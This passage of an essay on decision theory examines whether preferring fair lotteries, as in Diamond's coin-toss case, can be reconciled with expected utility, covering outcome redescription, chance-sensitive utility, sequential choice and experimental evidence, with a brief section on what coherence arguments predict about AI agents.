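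Experimenters can also measure δ directly. Suppose the agent gets 0, and a coin toss decides whether the other person gets 1 or loses 1. An agent that cares only about prospects thinks the toss is as good as both people getting 0. An agent with the α and β above thinks the toss is as good as both getting −0.8(1 − δ). If it is indifferent between the toss and both people losing 0.2, δ is 0.75.

The model also has some odd consequences when agents can randomise deliberately. *Stochastic Expected Inequity-Averse Choice* (2021) derives the choice probabilities implied by Saito's preferences and finds violations of both first-order stochastic dominance and regularity. First-order stochastic dominance requires that moving probability from worse to better outcomes never makes a lottery worse. Regularity requires that adding an option to a menu never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen.

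### Which axioms survive

All these rules rank lotteries completely and transitively, and the rankings are continuous if the functions in the rules are. The rules that favor fairness all violate independence and state-by-state dominance in Diamond's case, but they differ in which other properties they satisfy.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Mixture symmetry | Separability between people |
|---|---|---|---|
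| Symmetric quadratic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ex ante prioritarian | Yes | For some functions g | Yes |
| Generalised utilitarian | Yes, if all weights are positive | For some functions φᵢ | Yes |
| Geometric average | If nobody's expected utility is 0 | For two people with equal weights | If nobody's expected utility is 0 |
| Saito's mixed model, with inequality aversion and δ between 0 and 1 | No | No | No |

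The mixed model keeps the least, which bears out Fleurbaey's complaint about such mixtures.

### When people dislike risk

All of these rules except Saito's start from people's expected utilities, so they assume that the people themselves follow expected utility theory. Saito's uses expected payoffs instead. Epstein and Segal make this assumption about people to keep the focus on society, but they acknowledge reasons to doubt it. For example, someone who may be drafted into the army has to make plans before the draft lottery, and preferences over lotteries that require such planning generally violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

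In 2023 the philosophers Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson asked what Diamond's preference requires if we drop the assumption but keep ex ante Pareto. In the simplest case, two people share the same attitude to risk, and the answer depends on two amounts of the good. Let c be the amount that each person finds exactly as good as an even chance of the whole good. Let e be the amount that, if both people had it, the agent would find exactly as good as one having everything and the other nothing.

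1. Both people are indifferent between the coin toss and having c for certain. By ex ante Pareto, the agent ranks the toss equally with (c, c).
2. By the definition of e, the agent ranks giving everything to one person equally with (e, e).
3. It is better for both people to have more. The toss therefore wins exactly when c is greater than e.

A low c means people are averse to risk, and a low e means the agent is averse to inequality. So the agent prefers the toss exactly when it is more averse to inequality than the people are to risk. Suppose the good is $100, each person values an even chance of it the same as a certain $40, and the agent thinks giving it all to one person is as good as giving both $45. This agent dislikes inequality, but it should still give the $100 to one of them without a toss, because they are more averse to risk than it is to inequality.

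If we measure each person's good by their own expected utility, c is always ½, so any aversion to inequality is enough to favour the toss, and every strictly concave rule recommends it. If people's attitudes to risk differ, the toss is better when e is below everyone's c and worse when e is above everyone's c. When e is between their values of c, the answer depends on how the agent combines their interests.

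The condition can be demanding under rank-dependent utility, which weights outcomes by their rank within a lottery. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and each values a chance p of getting it at p² times its full value. An even chance is worth ¼ to each of them. An agent that adds up these values scores the draw at ½ and giving the kidney directly to one patient at 1, so it prefers the direct allocation. Under the square-root rule, both options score 1, so the agent is indifferent. Under the quadratic rule with λ = ½, it still prefers the direct allocation.

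Many experiments suggest that people overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. An agent that weighted each patient's chance this way and added up the results might hold a lottery among three patients but give something up to avoid one between two.

Lara Buchak, a leading defender of rank-dependent theories, argues that someone choosing for society from behind a veil of ignorance should adopt the most risk-averse attitude within reason. But if the agent doesn't know people's attitudes to risk, it will be as cautious about their prospects as about inequality between them. That makes c and e equal, so the agent is indifferent to the toss.

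Applying rank-dependent utility to the agent's own ranking doesn't help, because the theory still implies dominance. Under it, the value of a toss is the value of the worse outcome plus a weighted share of the difference between the two outcomes. In Diamond's case that difference is zero, so the toss is worth the same as either outcome.

The opposite attitude easily explains Diamond's preference. If people value a 50% chance of getting the kidney at more than half the value of the kidney, even an agent that simply adds up their interests will prefer the draw. Bradley and Stefánsson think people often value chances this way, and their theory, chance-sensitive utility, allows a chance to be good in itself.

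## Can fairness be written into the outcomes to restore expected utility?

The most common reply to Diamond is to count getting the place by favour and getting it by a fair draw as different outcomes. Broome defended this reply in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. The reply restores expected utility, but similar redescriptions would reconcile almost any other preference with it too, so defenders of the reply have to explain which redescriptions are legitimate.

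### Broome's defence

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to either person getting the place through a fair draw, but only 0.8 to either getting it through favouritism.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Ana the place | Ana, by favour: 0.8 | Ana, by favour: 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Toss for it | Ana, by fair draw: 1 | Ben, by fair draw: 1 | 1 |

The agent prefers the toss to A and to B, but values it the same as each of the toss's own prizes, which are also worth 1. State-by-state dominance holds because the toss now does better than A or B however the coin lands. The original proof fails at its last step, which treated the toss as an even mixture of A and B.

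The earlier resentment example worked similarly, but here nobody has to feel anything. If the organisers favour Ana in secret, they still treat Ben unfairly, and Broome counts this as a harm to him. If the harm is 0.2, giving Ana the place leaves the two of them with (1, −0.2), and the toss leaves them with (1, 0) or (0, 1). An agent that adds up these numbers gets 0.8 for giving Ana the place and 1 for the toss, so it can share Diamond's preference for the toss and still meet all of Harsanyi's conditions.

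Broome saw that this kind of redescription needs a limit. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. But Maurice can say that staying at home is a different outcome when the alternative was mountaineering, because it makes him look like a coward. He then has four outcomes, which he ranks consistently from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering. Anyone with cyclic preferences can do the same, so if we accept every redescription, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

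Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice therefore needs a good reason to care about looking like a coward. This principle conflicts with the view of David Hume's followers that preferences can be irrational only in combination.

In Diamond's case, the reason comes from Broome's theory of claims, under which giving the place to Ana treats Ben unfairly. But if Harsanyi is right that a fair draw improves nothing, "by favour" and "by fair draw" are the same outcome, and Diamond's agent violates independence after all. We therefore have to decide whether fair chances matter before we can use the principle, so the redescription can't settle that question.

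### Any ranking of chances will fit

Suppose the outcomes record people's exact chances. Let p be Ana's chance of the place and 1 − p Ben's, and choose any function v. We can give the utility v(p) to "Ana gets the place, having had a chance of p" and also to "Ben gets the place, Ana having had a chance of p". The expected utility of the draw is then

p·v(p) + (1 − p)·v(p) = v(p).

With v(p) = √p + √(1 − p), the agent ranks draws in the same order as the square-root rule. With v(p) = |p − ½|, it prefers more rigged draws. With v(p) = 1 − |p − 0.37|, its favourite draw gives Ana a 37% chance. All three agents maximise expected utility over the redescribed outcomes. The theory still excludes an agent whose ranking of the draws is cyclic or incomplete, but Maurice's method would also remove the cycles.

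Decision theorists noticed this problem early. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) quotes Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that with such flexibility in describing outcomes, "no longer is zero the same as zero". In 1975 Amos Tversky warned that without limits on redescription, the theory is empty both as a description of how people choose and as advice about how they should.

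Baccelli and Mongin add that these redescriptions usually save an axiom only by ensuring that it never applies. They would like the axiom and the redescribed outcomes together to imply the puzzling choice. In Diamond's case they don't, because independence is consistent with an agent valuing winning by favour at 0.8, 1 or 1.2. The preference for the toss comes entirely from the value we chose for winning by favour.

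### Outcomes that cannot be recombined

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent ranks every lottery over the outcomes, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. But no lottery can give "Ana wins the place in a fair draw" for certain, because a draw that Ana is certain to win isn't fair. Savage's theory has the same difficulty, since it requires, for every outcome and every state, an act that leads to that outcome in that state.

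Garrabrant's married couple faces this problem too. We could explain their choice by distinguishing "Atlanta, after an 80% chance of California" from "Atlanta, with no chance of California". But the first outcome can never have a probability above 20%, so the couple will never face most of the lotteries that the theorem requires them to rank. If we asked them to imagine such lotteries, their answers would have no connection to any choice they could make, and part of the theorem's appeal was that it let us work out an agent's utilities from its choices.

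The problem also explains why every function v passes. The outcome "Ana gets the place, having had a chance of p" has probability p in the draw that gives her that chance and probability zero in any other draw. Mixing two draws with different chances changes Ana's chance, and therefore all the outcomes. Independence compares mixtures that share a prize, so it never applies to the draws an agent could face.

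We can avoid some of this by describing outcomes more coarsely, recording only whether someone tossed a coin for the place or gave it away by favour. The organisers might cancel the course before the toss, so "Ana wins a toss" can have many probabilities. If an empty place is worth 0, the agent in the table above will accept up to a 20% risk of wasting the place to hold a toss. We can test whether it makes the same trade in other settings.

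But this agent doesn't always care about people's overall chances. Suppose it can either give the place to Ana or toss a coin for it, and the delay from tossing has a 10% chance of wasting the place. It prefers to toss, by 0.9 to 0.8, and so does the square-root agent, by 1.34 to 1. Now suppose an earlier coin toss decides who is in charge. On tails, another organiser will give the place to Ben, and on heads, our agent faces the same choice as before.

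| Plan if the first coin lands heads | Overall chances (Ana, Ben) | Coarse outcomes | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand the place to Ana | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 1.41 |
| Toss for it, with a 10% risk of waste | (0.225, 0.725) | 0.85 | 1.33 |

The agent with coarse outcomes still plans to toss a coin, as independence requires. The square-root agent switches to giving Ana the place, because the first coin has already made their chances equal. A designer could make the agent with coarse outcomes switch too, by counting a coin toss between two acts of favouritism as a fair draw. But then whether Ana got the place fairly depends on what would have happened on tails, and we can no longer combine the outcomes freely.

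### Disciplined and ad hoc redescriptions

Some redescriptions of outcomes are hard to object to. Amartya Sen described a guest who is too polite to take the largest slice of cake, whichever one that is. Offered two slices, the guest takes the smaller. When the host adds a third and larger slice, the guest takes the middle one, which they turned down the first time. These choices look inconsistent if the outcome is only which slice the guest gets, but almost everyone would accept "taking the largest slice" as part of the outcome.

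Baccelli and Mongin review three tests that philosophers have proposed for separating cases like this from mere excuses. Broome's test is whether it would be rational to prefer one outcome to the other. James Dreier's is whether the agent actually prefers one, and Philip Pettit's is whether the outcomes differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid. Dreier objected to Broome's test because a possible justification for a preference may not be the agent's own. If an agent tossed a coin because of a programming error, a good reason that someone thought of later would not make the agent fair-minded.

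Baccelli and Mongin think Dreier's test is the best of the three but hard to apply. We can ask Sen's guest about politeness, but it is much less clear what we would learn by asking someone who makes the Allais choices whether winning nothing on one ticket is a different outcome from winning nothing on another. Fairness seems closer to the politeness case, since many people readily say they care how someone was chosen.

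Baccelli and Mongin also object that defenders often count a consideration such as regret in some outcomes but leave it out of others where it also applies. A popular defence of the Allais choices is that winning nothing is worse if you passed up a certain prize, because you will regret it. But people who take the certain $2,400 may also feel regret if the draw shows that they could have had $2,500, so defenders have to count that regret too. Similarly, a defender of fair draws who holds that favouritism lowers the value of an outcome must also work out what the outcome is worth when it comes from a 60–40 draw, from a draw that someone secretly rigged, or from equal chances that nobody arranged, as in Fleurbaey's climate example.

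Their own proposal is to develop each redescription into a full theory and see whether it still works. When they do this for the Allais paradox using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they can keep the axiom or reproduce the choices, but not both.

### Chance-sensitive utility

Bradley and Stefánsson have developed the idea furthest for fair chances, treating chances as things an agent can care about alongside who gets what. In *How Valuable are Chances?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2015) give the example of Bob, whose father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. He can't value the chance as a means to getting the watch, and they argue that having the chance is part of being treated equally by his father.

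Bob rejects what they call Chance Neutrality, the view that once we know what happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. To model people like him, they use Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent ranks propositions by how good it would be to learn that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. Let L be the proposition that Ana has a chance p of the place and Ben has the rest. Then

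V(L) = p·V(Ana gets it and L) + (1 − p)·V(Ben gets it and L).

The weights are p and 1 − p because of David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires our degrees of belief to match the chances when we know them. If Chance Neutrality also held, we could drop L from the terms on the right, and the lottery's value would depend only on the chances and the values of the prizes. Stefánsson and Bradley call this result Linearity, and it is von Neumann and Morgenstern's formula in Jeffrey's terms.

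They argue that rationality doesn't require Linearity, citing a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she was. Under Linearity, only the falling value of extra money can explain her caution, and it would have to fall very steeply. If her utility for money is concave throughout, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all, which seems absurd. If she can dislike risk for its own sake, her first refusal doesn't commit her to the second.

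Jeffrey's framework eases the recombination problem. The agent only has to judge how good it would be to learn that Ana has won a fair draw, which is something it could learn. It doesn't have to rank a lottery that gives the outcome "Ana wins a fair draw" with certainty.

Chances can also have diminishing value, as money does. Bradley (2015), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, uses this to explain why people often prefer bets with known chances to bets with unknown ones. Suppose a chance p of a prize is worth √p. A known 50% chance is then worth about 0.71, but if the chance is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the bet is worth only 0.5 on average.

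If Ana and Ben both value chances this way, a utilitarian who adds up their interests gets the same scores as the square-root rule, 1.41 for the coin toss and 1 for giving Ana the place. The square-root curve now measures how good chances are for people, not how much the agent dislikes inequality. Bradley and Stefánsson also think a chance is good for people whether or not they want it, which gives an egalitarian a separate reason to spread chances evenly.

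The best draw is not always even. If a chance p is worth √p to Ana but 2p − p² to Ben, the total is highest when Ana has about a 40% chance and Ben 60%. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this but give two reasons for using even draws in practice. Planners rarely know how much different people value chances, and a policy of giving better chances to people who like risk would encourage everyone to become less cautious.

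With chance-sensitive utility, the ranking is still complete and transitive, and a lottery's value is still a weighted average. But Linearity is given up, so we can't work out what a lottery is worth from the chances and the separate values of the prizes. Giving up Linearity is not the same as giving up independence, as Stefánsson and Bradley point out. Someone who values a chance p of a single prize at √p still prefers a larger chance to a smaller one, as independence requires. But an agent that prefers Diamond's coin toss does violate independence if the outcomes in its lotteries specify only who gets what.

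In a related theory, the value of what happened depends on what could have happened. Stefánsson (2015), in *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism*, extends Jeffrey's theory to include these possibilities and argues that the extended theory captures ordinary views about fair chances better than classical decision theory does. Ben's loss can then be less bad if he would have won had the coin landed the other way.

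Bradley and Stefánsson acknowledge that their theory may permit too much without added constraints. It permits, for example, the agent whose favourite draw gives Ana a 37% chance. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) raises a more general worry that if agents can value uncertain prospects as ends in themselves, we can't defend even the least controversial principles of choice. For instance, it seems irrational to prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 30% chance of it, but we can only call this a mistake if we know that the person cares about nothing but the money. Stefánsson and Bradley describe a mountaineer who reasonably prefers a climb that might fail to one that is sure to succeed, because the risk is part of what makes climbing worthwhile.

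One possible constraint is the principle in Stefánsson's *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances* that, other things equal, it is better to raise the survival chance of someone more likely to die than that of someone less likely to die. Suppose Ana has a 37% chance of survival, Ben has a 50% chance, and we can add 13 percentage points to either. On this principle it is better to help Ana, which gives each of them 50%, so the principle rules out preferring to raise Ben to 63%. But this constraint is a moral judgement about chances and doesn't follow from the axioms of rational choice.

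### What expected utility predicts about AI agents

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a similar point about behaviour in general. If an outcome is a complete history of the world, an agent that follows any rule for choosing actions maximises expected utility for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the rule throughout and 0 to all the others. Shah's examples included a robot that does nothing but twitch. Even Gustafsson's job candidate, who pays $60 to get back to the original offer, could be maximising a utility function that is highest for paying three fees. Shah concluded that coherence arguments alone give us no reason to expect capable AI systems to pursue goals in any ordinary sense.

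Katja Grace replied in 2021 that coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards pursuing goals. If a system already wants certain things and gets fewer of them because it is inconsistent, it has a reason to become more consistent. This seems right when we know roughly what the system wants. But we can infer little from it about whether a system will value fair draws, because a system that wants fair draws and holds them isn't failing by its own standards.

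Another reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Schwarz favours this kind of approach in decision theory generally, keeping the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constraining the utility function. He concedes that for some purposes it may be more convenient to define utility only over material goods and change the rule instead. Either way, the predictions come largely from the restrictions. The claim that capable AI agents will maximise expected utility rules out a strict preference for Diamond's coin toss only if we add that their utility depends on nothing except who gets what.

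| What an outcome records | Can an expected utility maximiser strictly prefer the toss? | What the theory still rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the place | No | Preferring any lottery to all of its prizes |
| Who gets it, and whether by a toss or by favour | Yes | Changing plans because an earlier coin has evened out the chances |
| Who gets it, and everyone's exact chances | Yes | Little except cyclic or incomplete rankings of the draws |
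| The complete history of the world | Yes | No behaviour at all |

A fairness-minded agent can be an expected utility maximiser if its outcomes include how people were chosen or what chances they had. This tells us something about the agent only if we fix the description of outcomes before seeing its choices. If the description covers only the procedure, the agent is fair in a limited sense, and we can predict what it will do in new cases. If it covers everyone's exact chances, the agent can have any ex ante fair ranking, but expected utility theory then barely helps us predict which one.

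## What happens when an ex ante fair agent chooses in several steps?

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave the mother with one treat a second decision. After she tosses a coin and her daughter wins, her son argues that by her own preferences she should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving the treat to either child and is now about to give it to his sister. In *When Fair Isn’t Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) have the mother reply that he already had his chance.

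Most people will side with the mother. If her son wins the second toss, his sister can use the same argument, and Epstein and Segal point out that the tossing would then go on forever and nobody would get the good. But the son has found a real difficulty, because to refuse him, the mother has to let a toss that is already over affect what she does now. Without that toss, she would face the same two options and would choose to toss.

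### Hammond's theorem

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that every agent that violates independence has a difficulty of this kind. Given some technical assumptions, such an agent must violate at least one of two conditions on choices made in several steps. Dynamic consistency requires an agent to carry out, at each later step, the plan it judged best at the start. Decision-tree separability requires it to choose at each step as if the rest of the decision tree were the whole tree, ignoring what might have happened.

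Suppose an agent ranks X at least as high as Y. A chance event will give the agent a choice between X and Y with probability p, and will otherwise lead to Z.

1. By separability, the agent ignores Z when it reaches the choice, so it is willing to choose X.
2. By dynamic consistency, planning to choose X must have looked at least as good at the start as planning to choose Y.
3. Planning to choose X amounts to the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z, and planning to choose Y amounts to pY + (1 − p)Z. So pX + (1 − p)Z ≿ pY + (1 − p)Z, as independence requires.

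Step 3 assumes that the agent judges a plan only by the overall probabilities it gives to outcomes, an assumption economists call reduction. *The Pareto principle of optimal inequality* (Bommier and Zuber, 2009) lists several assumptions that can replace it, including indifference to when uncertainty is resolved.

In the mother's case, X is tossing again, Y is giving the treat to her daughter, and Z is giving it to her son. If she ignores the first toss, she prefers X to Y. But planning to toss again if her daughter wins the first toss gives her daughter a ¼ chance and her son a ¾ chance, while planning to stop after one toss gives each of them ½. At the start, she therefore prefers the plan to stop, which she can carry out only by violating separability.

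People who have a stake in the result face the same choice. *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency* (Trautmann and Wakker, 2010) gives an example in which a random device proposes to give a whole pie either to a woman or to another player, with equal probability. She can accept the proposal, or reject it and leave both of them with nothing. If the proposal gives the pie to the other player, she will see it as unfair if she considers only that division, but she may find it acceptable if she still counts the chance she had of getting the whole pie.

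Hammond's argument also assumes that the agent foresaw the later choice. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that dynamic consistency should concern only the contingencies an agent actually planned for. Hill writes about choice with unknown probabilities, but the point applies here too. If the mother never imagined that her son would ask for another toss, she had no plan for that case to break. This excuses an agent that is surprised once, but not one that knows more offers are coming.

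### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An agent that prefers fair draws can handle later choices in three ways. A naive agent chooses whatever looks best at each step without predicting its later choices. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices, working backwards from the last one, and treats them as fixed when it makes earlier ones. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it.

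The example of the last place on the training course shows how much this can matter. The organisers toss a coin and Ana wins. Before they can enrol her, someone offers another toss, but the delay would have a 0.1 probability of wasting the place. The same offer will come ten times, as long as the place is still there. The agent uses the square-root rule.

The naive agent treats every offer as if it were the last. Giving the place to the current winner scores 1. Tossing again gives Ana and Ben a 0.45 chance each, which scores 2√0.45 ≈ 1.34, so the agent accepts. The new toss picks a winner again, so the agent faces the same comparison and accepts another toss. Each extra toss multiplies both people's overall chances by 0.9. After ten extra tosses, each person's chance, judged from the start, has fallen from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.17.

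By the agent's own standard, this is worse than having no toss. Giving each person a 0.17 chance scores 0.84, while giving Ana the place outright scores 1. Seven extra tosses would have been enough to make tossing score lower than giving Ana the place. The agent resembles the job candidate who paid $60 to get back to the original offer, except that it has lost probability instead of money.

The sophisticated agent knows that it will accept the tenth offer, because 1.34 is greater than 1. If it declines the ninth, Ana and Ben each have a 0.45 chance of getting the place. If it accepts the ninth, the place has to remain available through two delays, and their chances fall to 0.405 each. It therefore declines the ninth offer and, by the same reasoning, all the earlier ones.

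| Agent | Offers accepted | Each person's chance, judged from the start | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | All ten | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Sophisticated | Only the tenth | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Resolute | None | 0.5 | 1.41 |

The sophisticated agent never breaks a plan, because it adopts only plans it expects to keep. But it still fails dynamic consistency, because it doesn't carry out the plan it ranks highest, which is to toss once and stop. Its first toss was also pointless, because the tenth offer would have produced the same chances of 0.45 each if the organisers had given Ana the place directly.

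Such an agent has a reason to restrict its own later choices. It would accept any risk of waste below 10% to prevent the later offers. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that organisations can make such commitments binding for people who share work. If colleagues agree to allocate the attractive tasks by a fair draw, a contract can hold the losers to the agreement after they have seen the result.

### What people do when they can choose again

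Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people revise fair draws, in a series of experiments with 702 participants. In each task, a computer had already allocated ten of 20 lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, often unevenly, and the participant allocated the other ten. The family with the winning ticket received $10.

Suppose the computer gives all ten of its tickets to the first family. Most participants then give their own ten to the second family, so that each has a 50% chance. In some rounds, participants unexpectedly learn that the winning ticket is one of their own ten, but not which one, and can reallocate those tickets. Many then split them five and five. If someone always does this, the first family wins half the time through the computer's tickets and another quarter of the time through the participant's, so its overall chance is 75%.

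In the most common pattern, seen in 44.3% of cases, participants first equalised the families' overall chances and then switched to an even split of their own tickets. In another 17.2%, they equalised overall chances and kept to that allocation. Switching was just as common among participants who had already made similar choices knowing the winning group of tickets.

Most of these preferences were more than tie-breakers. In one version, participants could increase the prize by giving all ten of their tickets to the family they had favoured less. They turned down an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases and an extra $5, half the original prize, in 47%. This is better evidence of a strict preference over people's chances than the 50–50 choices in Schmidt and Trautmann's experiment, which an indifferent person could also have made.

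The participants behaved like naive agents, but many of them did not seem to regard their switch as a mistake. When 72 participants could give up the chance to revise, they did so in 40.6% of cases and insisted on keeping it in 30.2%. Those who began by equalising overall chances were about twice as likely to insist on keeping it as those who began by splitting their own tickets evenly (33.7% against 15.8%). If people wanted to protect a fair draw from their later selves, the first group should have been especially keen to give up the chance to revise.

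Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to treat people equally at the moment of choice. Some participants asked in advance for an even split if one of their own tickets won. This rule explains the behaviour but doesn't remove the problem, because following it twice can leave one family with three times the other's chance.

### When foresight rules out a fair draw

In the repeated-toss case, foresight reduces Ana and Ben's chances by only 0.05. But it can also prevent a fair draw altogether. Bradley and Stefánsson show this in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* with an example that adds a third person. Suppose the agent can give the place to Cleo or toss a coin between Ana and Ben. Holding the toss reduces the winner's benefit from 1 to 0.9. After the coin lands, the agent can still give the place to Cleo, who would get the full benefit.

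With square roots, giving Cleo the place scores 1, and tossing a coin and following the result scores 2√0.45 ≈ 1.34. But once Ana has won the toss, giving her the place scores √0.9 ≈ 0.95, so an agent that re-evaluates at that point gives it to Cleo. The naive agent tosses the coin and then ignores the result. The sophisticated agent foresees this and gives Cleo the place immediately.

Bradley and Stefánsson think this is too pessimistic, because people often settle such matters by tossing a coin, even though they could reconsider afterwards. They argue that the toss benefits Ana and Ben before the coin lands, by giving each a chance. If chances are good in themselves, the loser keeps part of this benefit. An agent that gave the place to Cleo after all would take the benefit away from both, so it has a reason to honour the result. A sophisticated agent can predict that it will act on this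 reason, so it can hold the toss. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls this combination of foresight and resoluteness "wise choice".

The same account explains why the mother should refuse her son a second toss. If she tosses once more when his sister wins the first toss, he has a ¾ chance overall and his sister only ¼, so the second toss makes the procedure unfair. Another explanation, which Bradley and Stefánsson mention and consider compatible with this one, is that the winner now owns the good and the loser no longer has a claim to it.

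Whether the agent satisfies separability now depends on how we describe the outcomes. If an outcome lists only who gets what, the agent violates separability, because a past benefit affects its present choice. If the outcome also includes the chances people had, the agent formally satisfies separability, but separability then no longer requires the agent to ignore what might have happened. In either case, the solution depends on the claim that a chance benefits someone who goes on to lose. Harsanyi would reject that claim, and an agent that agrees with him never faces the problem because it doesn't value the toss.

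In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma makes a similar argument about sequences of choices in general. She claims that if an agent values uncertain prospects for their own sake, we can't establish that its behaviour in these sequences is irrational.

An agent that values fair draws may also want to avoid information. To use a coin fairly, the organisers have to decide who gets the place on heads and who gets it on tails before they learn how the coin landed. If someone tells them the result first, they can no longer use that toss for a fair draw. Bradley and Stefánsson think it begs the question to count this avoidance of information against the agent, since wanting a fair draw includes wanting not to know the result until the assignment is settled.

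### Updating the welfare function

Epstein and Segal give a rule for honouring a draw that doesn't require chances to benefit anyone in themselves. Let α be the probability of the branch of the tree that did not occur, and let q be the lottery that people would have faced there. The agent now has to choose between lotteries r and s. Under separability, it chooses r if r ≿ s. Under Epstein and Segal's rule, it chooses r if

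αq + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)s.

The agent thus ranks its remaining options by what each contributes to the whole plan, as judged from the start. In the repeated-toss case, Ben would have won if the coin had landed the other way, so the overall chances are the same as in the earlier example with two organisers. The agent again gives Ana the place, because that option scores 1.41 and the alternative scores 1.33.

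We can also express the rule as a change in the welfare function. If y lists people's expected utilities in the branch that did not occur, the agent ranks its remaining options x by

W*(x) = W(αy + (1 − α)x).

When W is quadratic, as Epstein and Segal's axioms require, W* is quadratic too. The coefficients aᵢⱼ stay the same, and each bᵢ becomes

bᵢ* = (bᵢ + 2αΣⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ)/(1 − α).

The agent therefore still satisfies the axioms after the coin has landed. If it treated everyone alike at the start, it now gives less weight to people who would have done better in the other branch. For an agent that adds up square roots, the updated score is still a sum with one term per person, but it no longer uses the same function for everyone.

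In their example, Ana and Ben both need the only unit of health, which is indivisible, and there are two units of money to divide between them. Health is worth 10 to either person. Getting no money is worth 0, one unit is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The welfare function is the product u₁u₂, where u₁ is Ana's utility and u₂ is Ben's. The best plan at the start is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected utility is then (12 + 2)/2 = 7, so the plan scores 7 × 7 = 49.

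Ana wins the health, and the agent still has to distribute the money. In the branch that did not occur, Ana would have had 2 and Ben 12. With α = ½, the updated function is u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂.

| Division of the money | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Original function | Updated function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | (12, 2) | 24 | 172 |
| Both units to Ben | (10, 3) | 30 | 156 |
| Both units to Ana | (13, 0) | 0 | 156 |

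If the agent applies the original function again after the toss, it gives all the money to Ben to compensate him for losing, because that option scores 30 and the equal split scores 24. The updated function keeps the equal split, which scores 172 against 156. Compensating the loser looks attractive only after the toss, because planning to do it beforehand would give each person an expected utility of 6.5 instead of 7.

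The rule gives Ana extra weight, even though she has just won and is far better off than Ben, because Ben would have had 12 in the other branch and the agent has already counted that in his favour. Epstein and Segal find this respect for the process compelling, and add that a government that reopened its decisions after every draw would probably lose credibility. They also think that Harsanyi's objections to randomising get much of their force from an unstated assumption that society evaluates everything afresh.

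To follow the rule after several draws, the agent has to remember what everyone would have had in every branch that did not occur, going back to some starting time.

### Choices that leave everyone with worse prospects

An agent can also run into trouble without anyone offering it extra tosses. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, describes a case in which a coin lands first and the agent then makes a single choice with no remaining uncertainty. With illustrative numbers, and Ana's wellbeing first:

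- If the coin lands heads, the agent chooses between (100, 100) and (142, 64).
- If it lands tails, the agent chooses between (100, 100) and (64, 142).

Under the square-root rule, the equal outcome scores 20 and either unequal one scores √142 + √64 ≈ 19.92, so the agent picks equality however the coin lands. But before the toss, each of its possible plans gives Ana and Ben the following expectations.

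| Plan | Ana expects | Ben expects | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality on both sides | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Inequality on heads only | 121 | 82 | 20.06 |
| Inequality on tails only | 82 | 121 | 20.06 |
| Inequality on both sides | 103 | 103 | 20.30 |

Choosing inequality in both branches would have given both people a better prospect and is the best plan by the agent's own rule, but the agent carries out the worst of the four plans. Foresight makes no difference because each choice is the last in its branch, so naive and sophisticated agents do the same thing.

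The case has the same structure as the earlier choice between Wide and Narrow, but Gustafsson uses it specifically against ex ante prioritarianism. Defenders of that view often cite its respect for ex ante Pareto as an advantage over ex post prioritarianism, which can rule out a gamble that is better for Ana. Gustafsson sees no good reason to accept Pareto for single choices but not for plans, and if he is right, ex ante prioritarianism loses this advantage.

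His argument works for every strictly concave function, not just the square root. Under any such function, a loss from a given level matters more than an equal gain, and so more than a slightly larger one. Here, Ben's loss of 36 outweighs Ana's gain of 42. When the coin can land either way, each person has an equal chance of the loss and the larger gain, so each expects to benefit.

One defence is that the agent can't follow the better plan, because it knows that it will choose equality after the toss. Gustafsson replies that only the agent's own rule prevents it from following the plan, and that rule is what we are assessing. He also considers the objection that nobody can intend to do what they know they won't do. He answers that such an intention might be irrational but still seems possible to form.

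### How much inequality aversion can a separable agent have?

In a Louvain discussion paper, Bommier and Zuber prove a more general result about Pareto and choices over time. If two observers rank social options in ways that respect ex ante Pareto, dynamic consistency and separability, neither can be more averse to inequality than the other.

The result depends on a comparison of observers' inequality aversion. One option is more unequal than another if the worse-off person has no more, the better-off person has no less, and at least one of the two amounts differs. Observer 1 is at least as inequality averse as Observer 2 if Observer 2 accepts every move to a more unequal option that Observer 1 accepts.

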